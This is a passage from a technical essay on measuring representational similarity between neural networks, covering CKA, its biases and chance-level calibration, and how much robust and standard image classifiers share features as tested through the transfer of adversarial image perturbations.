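The squares of the entries add up to 40, so CKA is $40/(\sqrt{40}\sqrt{40})=1$.

Kornblith and colleagues also show how the score relates to individual neurons. The numerator equals $\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)$, which is the same as $\|Y^\top X\|_F^2$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

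Each entry of $Y^\top X$ is the dot product between the activations of one neuron in A and one in B. Comparing the two tables is therefore equivalent to squaring these products and summing over all pairs of neurons. Procrustes alignment uses the same matrix but sums its singular values, whereas CKA sums their squares, so CKA gives more weight to the strongest shared directions.

The kernel is the function that scores how similar two pictures are. Linear CKA uses the dot product. A common alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which emphasizes close neighbours when $\sigma$ is small. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results with both in most experiments, and later researchers have mostly used the linear version.

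### Which differences change the score

Linear CKA does not change if all of a network's vectors shift by a constant, rotate together or scale by a common factor, as *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) sets out. Centring removes the shift, and the denominator removes the scale. A rotation $R$, such as a reordering of the neurons, cancels because $(XR)(XR)^\top = XRR^\top X^\top = XX^\top$.

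Stretching a single coordinate changes the CKA score. Tripling the second coordinate in network A moves the three points to (2, 0), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), and the CKA between the old and new points is $72/(\sqrt{40}\sqrt{360})=0.6$. Like the plain cosine, CKA is therefore sensitive to rescaled ReLU neurons, so two networks that compute the same function can score well below 1.

Kornblith and colleagues defend this sensitivity by arguing that training also depends on scale. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, and networks with different random initializations develop similar large principal components. How much a representation varies in each direction may therefore be part of what the networks learn in common. This argument is less convincing for comparisons between robust and standard networks, because they are trained differently.

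### Describing a picture by its cosines to anchors

CKA produces one number for a whole set of pictures. Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues proposed in 2023, allow a comparison for each picture. The method fixes a set of anchor pictures $a_1,\dots,a_k$ and replaces the representation $R(x)$ with its cosines to the anchors:

$$r(x)=\big(\cos(R(x),R(a_1)),\;\dots,\;\cos(R(x),R(a_k))\big).$$

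If the three pictures above serve as anchors, the first picture becomes the vector (1, −0.71, −0.71) in both networks. Each entry has the same meaning in both, so we can compare the two vectors with an ordinary cosine, without alignment, even if the original layers had different widths. Rotation and overall scale no longer affect the comparison, and neither does the length of an individual picture's original vector. In CKA, pictures with longer vectors carry more weight.

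The positive activations of ReLU networks inflate the similarity here too. If every cosine to an anchor lies between 0.7 and 0.9, two relative representations will have a cosine of at least 0.96 whether or not the networks represent the inputs similarly. Centring the activations first reduces this problem. The anchors also need to be varied, since a set of only cat images would reveal little about how a network distinguishes trucks from ships.

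### What a high score reflects

Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten networks with the same architecture, trained on CIFAR-10 from different initializations. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another, which ought to be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for methods based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the most strongly correlated directions in two layers. On Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, all the methods did reasonably well. These results are good evidence that CKA can rank layers by similarity, but they do not show how much two layers at the same depth have in common.

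Writing CKA in terms of principal components helps with that question:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_X^i\lambda_Y^j\,\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}} .$$

Here $u_X^i$ is the $i$-th principal component of $X$, written as a unit-length vector with one value per picture, and $\lambda_X^i$ is the variance it accounts for. The numerator weights each component in proportion to its variance.

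Kornblith and colleagues found that two of their CIFAR-10 networks shared a subspace of only about ten dimensions in the 64-neuron penultimate layer, about as many as there are classes. This suggests that much of the agreement at this layer concerns which class a picture belongs to. If two networks each mapped every picture of a class to a single point, with the ten points equally far apart, their tables would be the same up to scale and CKA would be 1, even if one network recognized cats by their fur and the other by the shape of their ears. Real networks do not collapse classes so completely, but some of the CKA between any two accurate classifiers will come from grouping pictures by class.

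### Similarity already present in the pictures

Two networks' similarity tables can match because both resemble the table for the raw pixels. Two photographs taken against a blue sky, for example, have similar pixels, and early layers preserve much of that similarity whether or not they have been trained. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* by adding different random noise to the weights of two copies of ResNet-18. On 20 CIFAR-10 pictures, the first layers of the two copies had a CKA of 0.99. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and a version of it trained further on CIFAR-10 scored slightly lower, at 0.95, although those two should have far more in common.

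Their remedy is to compute the table $K_0$ for the pixels, subtract the multiple of it that best fits each network's table, and compare what remains:

$$\tilde K = K-\alpha K_0, \qquad \tilde L = L-\beta K_0 .$$

They also remove the negative eigenvalues that the subtraction can create, because CKA needs valid kernel matrices. The corrected scores were 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, which is the expected order.

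In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 with 50 ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and counted how many pairs scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. In the third and fourth of eight blocks of layers, all the trained pairs did so with the corrected version of CKA, but none did with ordinary CKA. The size of this advantage depends on how one makes the random networks. In the preprint, Cui and colleagues also permuted the trained network's weights. Against that baseline, ordinary CKA gave significantly higher scores for every trained pair in the third block and 28% of them in the fourth. Both versions failed almost completely in the last four blocks. Cui and colleagues suggest that the high-level representations really differ there, because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes.

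The correction assumes that pixel similarity simply adds to whatever the network has learned, which is less plausible in deep layers. Cui and colleagues expect ordinary and corrected CKA to lead to much the same conclusions for networks trained on the same dataset with different initializations or architectures, so the correction would probably change little when researchers compare the penultimate layers of CIFAR-10 classifiers. It could matter more in earlier layers. If adversarial training makes a network preserve more of the similarity between raw pictures, two robust networks would score higher on ordinary CKA for a reason unrelated to any particular features they had learned.

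### A few pictures can decide the score

When a single principal component accounts for nearly all the variance in both layers, CKA reduces to the squared cosine between the two first components. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, found such dominant components in networks that were very wide or deep relative to their training set. Many consecutive layers in such a network had almost the same representation according to CKA, but the same layers had very different representations in a network trained from another random seed.

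Nguyen and colleagues traced both results to a small group of pictures. In a ResNet-164 trained on CIFAR-10, most pictures had small projections on the first component, but a few had projections orders of magnitude larger. Those few all had blue backgrounds. In a second network that differed only in its seed, the dominant pictures had white backgrounds. A plain blue image activated the first network's hidden layers even more strongly than the photographs did, while a plain white one activated them much less.

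Leaving out the 10% most dominant pictures removed the block of near-identical layers in all three networks examined, and 1% was enough in one of them. During training, randomly altering the colours of the pictures weakened the effect, and a penalty on the first principal component eliminated it. A low CKA between two large networks may therefore mean only that they react strongly to different backgrounds. Small networks trained on CIFAR-10 did not have this problem.

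Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far such pictures can lower the score. Take a copy of a representation $X$, leave a share $\rho$ of the pictures where they are, and move the rest a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar x_S\|^2}{\overline{\|x\|^2}}\cdot\sqrt{D}, \qquad D=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

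where $\bar x_S$ is the mean vector of the unmoved pictures, $\overline{\|x\|^2}$ is the average squared length over all pictures, and $D$ is the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the representation effectively uses. After centring, moving one picture is equivalent to moving all the others the opposite way, so the formula also covers a single outlier. For one picture of average length among 10,000, with $D=20$, the limit is about 0.0004, although the other 9,999 pictures have kept their positions relative to one another.

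Davari and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 network's last-hidden-layer representations of a set of pictures and shifted some of them in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered representations fell to nearly 0, although one linear classifier could still label both with over 90% accuracy. Shifting the representation of a single picture could also lower CKA, but the shift had to be much larger.

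They then retrained a network to keep its outputs while changing the CKA between its own layers. Accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after they made all layers as similar as possible, and 85.4% after they made them as dissimilar as possible. They also arranged the scores so that a heat map of them formed a Christmas tree or a goblin, and accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. In one of the altered networks, a subset of pictures from a single class had moved far away from the rest, as the formula would suggest.

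High CKA scores can also be misleading. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with one trained on random labels and with an untrained one. CKA between the early layers was high, even though their filters looked very different and were not equally useful for classification.

Davari and colleagues acknowledge that many applications may never encounter these deliberate manipulations. They advise particular caution when the models were trained differently, as robust and standard networks are. An RBF kernel with a small $\sigma$ withstood the shifts in their artificial data, but it was worse at matching layers in the test by Kornblith and colleagues, with 80.6% correct. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures together, including Procrustes distance.

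Variation that serves no purpose can also lower the CKA between networks that share a representation. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two identical representations and adds many neurons with strong random noise to one of them. If the original representation has $k$ dimensions and there are $P$ inputs, CKA falls to roughly $\sqrt{k/P}$ or less. With ten dimensions and 10,000 pictures, that is about 0.03. If standard networks have more of this variation than robust ones, they could score lower even if they shared as many useful features.

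### Whether the score tracks behaviour

A good similarity measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore those that don't. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested measures against this standard in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They took the last-layer representations of BERT, a language model, and deleted their principal components one by one, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they trained a linear classifier on the remaining components to tell whether a sentence was positive or negative. They also measured the distance between the original and reduced representations, and counted the change as detectable once that distance exceeded the usual distance between two BERT models trained from different seeds.

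| Measure | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The classifier had started at 80%, and guessing would give 50%. CKA did not detect the loss of most of the useful information because that information lay in directions with little variance. Two robust networks could therefore have a high CKA because they agree on their few strongest directions, and still differ in many weaker features that help with the task.

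Projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations, was the most sensitive to deletions but also reacted strongly to random initialization. By this measure, the seventh layers of two BERT models were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own model. CKA was much better at distinguishing differences between nearby layers from differences caused by initialization, and Procrustes distance fell between the two.

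Ding and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 30,480 examples. In each set, they checked whether representations further from a reference representation also differed more from it in accuracy. Procrustes distance did consistently well. However, in one set of models, no measure predicted differences in accuracy on unfamiliar data better than chance. Cui and colleagues later ran a similar test with 50 CIFAR-10 networks and corrupted images. The rank correlation between dissimilarity and the difference in accuracy was 0.139 for ordinary CKA and 0.145 for their corrected version. Neither measure would be much use for predicting how similar two networks' accuracies are on such images.

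A difference in accuracy is a crude standard, since two networks can be right equally often on different pictures. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, also tests whether networks with more dissimilar representations assign more dissimilar probabilities to the classes. In other tests, *ReSi* uses groups of networks built to be similar within a group and different across groups, and checks whether a measure recovers the groups. The measure only has to score pairs from the same group as more similar than pairs from different groups, so nobody has to decide whether a CKA of 0.7 is high.

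No single measure is yet reliable for every purpose. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) note in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that measures which ignore different transformations can lead to qualitatively different conclusions about the same networks. When CKA and Procrustes distance give different results on whether robust networks are more alike, the difference may be informative, since CKA depends more heavily on the largest components.

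### The choice of pictures

Every entry in the two tables depends on the pictures that researchers choose, so CKA describes a pair of networks on a particular dataset. Cui and colleagues found an example of this problem with XLM-RoBERTa, a language model trained on 100 languages. They trained separate copies further on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, and compared each with the original model on sentences in that language. Languages further from English should have changed the model more, resulting in lower CKA. But the rank correlation between CKA and similarity to English was −0.23. After the correction for input similarity, it was 0.72.

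Even the ranking of model pairs by similarity can depend on the dataset. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) attributes the consistency of such comparisons to what the models were trained to do. It also reports that 10,000 ImageNet pictures, ten per class, were enough for a stable linear CKA score. CKA with an RBF kernel and a small $\sigma$ needed 30,000, because the similarities between close neighbours depend more on the details of individual pictures. A stable score still applies only to the kind of picture in the sample. If features such as fur and ears appear together in the pictures, CKA cannot distinguish a network that uses one from a network that uses the other. Images rebuilt from a single network's features address this problem.

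### Comparing the score with shuffled pictures

CKA does not search for a rotation, but unrelated representations still score above 0 on a finite set of pictures. Suppose both layers have $d$ neurons whose activations are independent draws from a normal distribution. The expected numerator is then about $md^2$, while each table's sum of squares is about $m^2d+md^2$. Their ratio is

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{d}{m+d}.$$

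For 512 neurons, this gives 0.05 with 10,000 pictures, 0.5 with 512 pictures and 0.91 with 50. The excess comes from the diagonals of the two tables. Every picture has a large dot product with itself in any network, so the diagonal entries match even when the other entries don't. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes an unbiased estimator that sets the diagonal entries to zero.

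If the neurons are correlated, the participation ratio $D$ replaces $d$, and the chance level is lower. With $D=20$ and 10,000 pictures, it is only 0.002. Chance is therefore a minor concern for penultimate layers on the full CIFAR-10 test set, but a serious one in small experiments, such as the one that gave a CKA of 0.99 between the two random ResNets. The first layer of a ResNet-18 has 64 channels, and unrelated vectors with 64 independent entries would score about 0.76 on 20 pictures, so the similarity of the inputs may not be the only explanation for the 0.99.

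Gröger and colleagues measure the chance level by shuffling. They keep the rows of $X$ in place and randomly reorder the rows of $Y$, which preserves everything about each network's activations except the correspondence between pictures. They repeat the shuffle, usually 200 times, and take the score $\tau$ that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

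A raw CKA of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if $\tau$ is 0.5, and stays close to 0.6 if $\tau$ is near 0. The procedure works for any measure with a maximum of 1. For CKA, it closely matches the analytical correction in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024).

Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. This inflates scores further, because the maximum rises with the number of comparisons even for unrelated networks. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by applying the same shuffle to every layer, taking the highest score after each shuffle, and using those maxima as the baseline. In their simulations, calibrating each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum did not remove the inflation.

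Gröger and colleagues used the method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even between image models and text models. Gröger and colleagues followed the original procedure, with 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairs of vision and language models. Some layers had eight times as many dimensions as there were images, and at that ratio the formula above gives a chance CKA of 0.89. The researchers then computed how strongly each measure rose with the language model's ability.

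| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw | Correlation with ability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The last measure finds each input's ten nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many appear in both sets. Its chance level is only $10/1023$, or about 0.01, and does not depend on the width of the layer. After calibration, more capable models still agreed more on which inputs are close together, but CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. An RBF version of CKA restricted to small distances showed no alignment, so the models agreed on which inputs were neighbours but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern with video models. They conclude that neural networks converge on shared neighbourhoods, and treat this as a weaker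 form of the original hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) has since applied their shuffling procedure to every alignment measure in its experiments.

Two classifiers trained on the same labels can easily score above a full-shuffle baseline, because any pair that separates cats from trucks will do so, whatever features they use. Gröger and colleagues note that if inputs come in groups, the shuffle has to preserve the groups. Shuffling pictures only within their own class would leave the class structure intact in both networks, so a score above that baseline would mean that the networks also represent differences among cats in similar ways.

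## Testing overlap with images altered for another network

Altering a picture can separate features that normally appear together, such as a cat's fur and ears. If a small change raises the first network's response to fur but hardly moves the second network's representation, the second network probably doesn't detect fur in the same way. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) used this idea in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* to measure overlap between separately trained networks.

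The measure needs two photographs of different classes, a target $x$ and a starting image $y_0$. Springer and colleagues alter $y_0$ slightly until a source network $A$ represents the result, $y$, almost as it represents $x$. They then give $x$ and $y$ to a destination network $B$, which played no part in the alteration, and compute

$$\cos\big(R_B(x),\,R_B(y)\big), \qquad\text{where}\quad R_A(y)\approx R_A(x).$$

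Both vectors come from $B$, so the comparison needs no alignment, and the layers of $A$ and $B$ can have different widths.

Suppose $B$ has one neuron each for wheels, headlights and fur, and represents a truck as (1, 1, 0) and a cat as (0, 0, 1), so the cosine between them is 0. We alter the cat picture until $A$ represents it like the truck. If $A$ relies on wheels and fur but not on headlights, $B$ may represent the altered picture as (1, 0, 0), and the cosine rises to 0.71. If $A$ relies only on patterns that don't affect $B$, the vector stays at (0, 0, 1) and the cosine stays at 0. The alteration only has to contain the pattern that both networks use to detect wheels, even if it doesn't look like a wheel to a person.

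Swapping the two networks can change the score. If $A$ detects wheels, headlights, fur and a dozen other things, an image altered to match the target on all of them in $A$ gives $B$ the vector (1, 1, 0) and a cosine of 1. An image matched in $B$ could still differ from the target in $A$'s dozen other features. A high score means that $A$'s features cover most of $B$'s, but $B$'s may not cover most of $A$'s.

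### Ten sources and twelve destinations

Springer and colleagues used ten ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet as sources. One was a standard model, and the other nine had robustness levels from 0.01 to 5 in the L2 norm. The destinations were eight convolutional networks and four transformer-based networks (ViT, LeViT, CCT and CLIP). CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions rather than to assign ImageNet classes. For each source, they paired each of 10 target images with each of 990 starting images, all from different classes, which gave 9,900 pairs. No alteration could change a colour value by more than 16/255.

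The lower robustness levels correspond to very small image changes. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, $\varepsilon=0.1$ allows every colour value to change by about 0.00026, roughly a fifteenth of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The alterations made for the other network could be far larger, with an L2 norm of up to 24.

The table gives the average cosine for seven of the destinations.

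| Destination | Source ε = 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.462 | 0.594 | 0.572 | 0.543 | 0.449 | 0.404 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.284 | 0.497 | 0.510 | 0.484 | 0.380 | 0.321 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.706 | 0.679 | 0.616 | 0.584 |
| EfficientNetB4 | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.226 | 0.202 | 0.112 | 0.074 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.120 | 0.086 |
| LeViT | 0.051 | 0.165 | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.107 | 0.070 |
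| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.581 | 0.566 |

For all twelve destinations, every source from $\varepsilon=0.01$ to $\varepsilon=1$ gave a higher average than the standard source. The average peaked at $\varepsilon=0.1$ for seven of the eight convolutional networks, at 0.5 for the eighth, ResNet50V2, and between 0.25 and 1 for the transformers.

Springer and colleagues infer from the standard source's low scores that standard networks may share few features with one another, or only a few that are very easy to manipulate. They think the features of slightly robust networks overlap substantially with those of every standard network they tested. Very robust networks overlap less because they ignore many of the non-robust features that standard networks rely on. If this is right, researchers could learn about the features that standard networks generally use by studying one slightly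 robust network.

The claim about very robust networks needs a qualification, because these sources did clearly worse than slightly robust ones but not consistently worse than the standard one. At $\varepsilon=5$, six destinations scored lower than they did with the standard source, five (including all four transformers) scored higher, and VGG16 scored the same.

When the experiment was repeated on CIFAR-10, similarity rose less and fell more steeply. Xception rose from 0.609 with the standard source to 0.667 at $\varepsilon=0.05$, then fell to 0.494 at $\varepsilon=1$. CLIP barely changed, going from 0.768 to 0.773 and then 0.755. All ten destinations scored lower at $\varepsilon=1$ than with the standard source. The convolutional destinations had started from ImageNet weights, so they weren't trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

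The twelve ImageNet rows all depend on the same ten source networks, one per robustness level, so they are not independent confirmations. An unusually good source would raise every row. Luck is unlikely to explain the overall shape, because the results rise and fall smoothly across the ten levels, but small differences between neighbouring levels could easily come from the particular training runs.

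### The missing baseline

Only changes within a row are meaningful, because a higher cosine in one row than in another doesn't necessarily mean more shared features. With the standard ResNet-50 as the source, CLIP's cosine is eight times ViT's. But when Springer and colleagues altered pictures so that this source would assign them a chosen wrong class, CLIP assigned that class to only 0.4% of them and ViT to 3.9%.

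CLIP's cosine may be high partly because even unrelated pictures can have similar vectors inside the same network. The natural baseline is the cosine between the target $x$ and the unaltered starting image $y_0$ in each destination network. Springer and colleagues give a baseline for their class-targeted attacks but not for the cosines.

Measurements by Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, suggest that the baseline could be high. They computed the cosine between every pair of 5,000 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes. The average was 0.56 in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, 0.47 in CLIP's image network, and 0.99 in a ResNet with random weights. The random network would probably score close to 1 as a destination for any source, although it has learned nothing.

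These baselines come from different pictures, and ResNet-18 was not one of the destinations. Pictures from a thousand different ImageNet classes may well have less in common than MSCOCO scenes. If the figure of 0.47 applied to CLIP, though, the standard source would have moved the altered images only 11% of the way from the baseline to a perfect match, compared with 18% for the most robust source and 27% for the best source. The rise from 0.529 to 0.613 would then mean that the overlap more than doubled, although it looks small in the table. It would also be harder to defend describing CLIP's overlap as "high".

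The missing baseline does not undermine the peak, because the cosine between $x$ and $y_0$ depends on the destination and the pictures, not on the source. Springer and colleagues also plotted the altered images' representations with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbours together when drawing high-dimensional points on a plane. Images with the same target formed tight clusters in the destination networks when the source was slightly robust, but mostly did not when it was standard. This is some evidence that the alterations moved images towards their own targets. It could easily be tested numerically on the same images by comparing each one's cosine to its own target with its cosines to the other nine.

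### When a match in the source does not carry over

Two networks can get a low score with the standard source even if they detect the same things in photographs. Suppose both have a neuron that responds to fur in every ordinary picture. A standard network is sensitive to faint patterns, so the search can find one that activates $A$'s fur neuron when no fur is present. $B$'s neuron may be sensitive to different patterns and not respond to this one. The cosine will then be low, even though the two neurons give the same responses to all real photographs.

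Whether these networks share a feature depends on which images are considered. The two fur neurons respond identically to natural photographs but differently to some other images. CKA measured on natural photographs would not distinguish them, so a high CKA on ordinary images is compatible with a low cosine on altered ones.

The fall at high robustness may have a different cause. A very robust network's representation changes little under small alterations, so the search may reach its limit of 16/255 before $A$'s representation of $y$ matches its representation of $x$. An incomplete match in $A$ would lower the cosine in $B$ even if the two networks had the same features. Springer and colleagues list the cosines in the destinations but not in the sources, so readers cannot use the table to distinguish this explanation from theirs.

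Their other experiments offer indirect evidence that an incomplete match is not the whole explanation. They tested class-targeted alterations on robust destination networks, with $\varepsilon=3$. Alterations made with the standard source did not transfer, and the success rate was substantially higher for more robust sources. Robust sources could therefore still produce effective alterations within the same limit. However, pushing an image into another class is easier than matching an entire representation.

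### Smoothness as a rival explanation

The peak also appears when researchers measure predicted classes. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) explain it without referring to shared features. They trained source networks from three random seeds at each robustness level on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. Attacks transferred best from slightly robust sources, so the class-level peak does not depend on a single training run.

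They explain the peak by two properties that change in opposite directions. One is gradient similarity, the cosine between the gradients of the two networks' losses with respect to the picture:

$$\cos\big(\nabla_x L_A(x),\;\nabla_x L_B(x)\big).$$

Each gradient has one entry per colour value, so this cosine needs no alignment either. A high cosine means the same small change to the picture raises the loss in both networks. The other property is smoothness, which Zhang and colleagues measure by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. When this eigenvalue is small, the gradient changes little as the picture changes, and an alteration depends less on irregularities in one network's loss.

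As $\varepsilon$ rises, the source network becomes smoother but its gradients become less similar to those of standard networks. Transfer improves at first because the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity, then worsens as the gradients diverge further. Zhang and colleagues attribute the divergence to adversarial training's use of altered images, which lie outside the distribution of natural ones. They supported this explanation by finding that ordinary data augmentation, such as mixing two images or cutting out part of one, also lowered gradient similarity.

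They also produced better source networks without adversarial training. Their best methods combined a penalty on how sensitive the network is to small input changes with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights where nearby weights also give a low loss. A peak in transfer is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training in particular gives networks shared features.

The two explanations partly overlap, however. The gradient of a linear feature $f(x)=w\cdot x+c$ is $w$, so a penalty on the gradient's size discourages the same fragile features that adversarial training discourages. We would also expect gradients to diverge if robust networks stopped using features that standard networks rely on. Zhang and colleagues' account adds another plausible cause for the peak but does not rule out shared features.

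### Fragile features inside robust patterns

Earlier the same year, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) proposed a reason why standard networks might overlap with slightly robust ones but not with each other. A robust feature might respond to the shape of a whole dog, and a non-robust feature to the texture of its nose. Many such details predict "dog" about equally well, so two standard networks may learn different ones. Springer and colleagues call these non-robust features entangled with the robust feature, because they respond to parts of the same pattern. Non-robust features could instead respond to accidents of the dataset unrelated to dogs.

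To test this, they trained networks on the relabelled training sets of Ilyas and colleagues, from which a network should learn mainly non-robust features. They then tested these networks on images rebuilt from another network's features, so that only that other network's features should predict the label. If non-robust features were unrelated to robust ones, the networks trained on relabelled images should do no better than guessing on images rebuilt from a robust network. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.

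| Network tested | Original test images | Rebuilt from ε = 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.1% | 58.3% | 79.9% | 75.1% | 69.2% | 56.3% |
| Robust (ε = 1/2) | 86.5% | 9.9% | 18.2% | 70.5% | 86.5% | 70.0% |
| Relabelled, random target class | 46.8% | 38.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| Relabelled, target class by fixed rule | 21.9% | 31.8% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |

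In the last row, a network that relies on robust features should score below 10%. The scores of 11% to 14% are only slightly above guessing, but the sampling error on 10,000 test images is about 0.3 percentage points. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives 11%, the corresponding scores were 22% to 24%.

This is reasonable evidence that some non-robust features are entangled with robust ones. It is weaker evidence of how many are, because the scores combine the help from entangled features with the harm from robust ones. The rebuilt images may also contain some fragile patterns, especially when the network used to rebuild them is only slightly robust.

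The standard network's accuracies follow much the same pattern as the cosines in the later experiment. Accuracy was 58.3% on images rebuilt from another standard network, highest on images from a network with $\varepsilon=1/32$, and 56.3% at $\varepsilon=1$. Springer and colleagues conclude that robust features are more universal, and that even slight robustness helps. Repeating the test with different initial weights for the standard network gave the same pattern.

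### Robust networks as destinations

The peak at slight robustness may depend as much on the destination networks as on the sources. In the CIFAR-10 table, the robust network did no better than guessing on images rebuilt from a standard network. It scored only 18.2% when the source had $\varepsilon=1/16$, which is close to the source level that worked best for the standard network, and 70.0% when the source had $\varepsilon=1$. Its 86.5% at $\varepsilon=1/2$ equals its accuracy on the original images, which suggests that the same network was the source, so that figure is weak evidence about overlap. The figures on either side of it still suggest that robust networks share more with other robust networks than with slightly robust ones.

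The pattern was weaker on the nine-class ImageNet images, where the robust network's accuracy rose only from 44.1% with a standard source to 56.0% at $\varepsilon=1$. The class-targeted attacks on robust ImageNet networks were consistent with the pattern, since their success kept increasing with the source's robustness. But Springer and colleagues did not measure the cosines inside those robust destinations, which would have been the most direct test of whether robust networks resemble one another. They also used only ResNet-50 as the source architecture, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

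A later experiment used more architectures but measured only predicted classes. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, altered 2,000 ImageNet pictures using four small architectures and tested them on eight larger ones, with standard and robust versions of each. The larger robust networks correctly classified 48.1% of the pictures altered using standard networks, but only 13.2% of those altered using robust ones. The accuracy of the larger standard networks fell much less, from 32.9% to 26.6%. Pictures altered using robust convolutional networks were also effective against robust transformers, and vice versa.

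Awad and colleagues take this as a sign that adversarial training gives different models similar robust features. The comparison for the robust destinations is convincing within its limits, because only the source changes. But an attack counted as successful whenever it produced a wrong answer, so two destinations could both fail on a picture for different reasons, and neither has to represent it as the source does.

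A source's robustness did not predict transfer in every setting. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by how well they resisted a standard set of strong attacks, and randomly chose one from each tenth of the ranking. The correlation between a source's robustness and the success of its attacks lay between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack. This is a weak test because, with ten models, even a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance, and a correlation coefficient can miss a relationship that rises and then falls.

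### Whether CKA predicts transfer

If images altered to fool one network also fool another because the two share features, this might happen more often between networks with a higher CKA. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested this with 20 convolutional networks. CKA between pairs ranged from 0.32 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.45. No attack's success correlated consistently with CKA across all the networks. For example, SqueezeNet was most similar to MNASNet, yet attacks between the two were among the least successful.

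Part of the problem may be that Klause and Bunzel averaged CKA over the layers of both networks, so the score for two networks included comparisons between early and late layers. They also tried comparing only layers at similar depths, but this gave no better results.

A decision tree, which predicts a number through a series of yes-or-no splits, appeared to do much better for some attacks. For targeted black-box attacks, which do not use the source network's gradients, 96% of its predictions were within one percentage point of the true success rate. For the two gradient-based attacks whose success varied most, at most 4% of its predictions were that close, and the tree did worse overall than always predicting the average.

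The good predictions may depend little on CKA. Klause and Bunzel also gave the tree the number of layers in each network, which nearly identifies the network, so the tree could have learned how vulnerable each network was without using the similarity score. The success rates are also hard to interpret because targeted attacks transferred better than untargeted ones, the reverse of the usual finding.

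Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, nevertheless cite this result as evidence that CKA can estimate the success of black-box attacks. They recommend testing a new model with attacks from at least one similar network and one dissimilar one, and suggest CKA thresholds of about 0.55 and 0.35. They report no new experiment. Choosing varied sources is sensible whether or not CKA predicts transfer, but the evidence so far doesn't support using CKA to estimate the risk.

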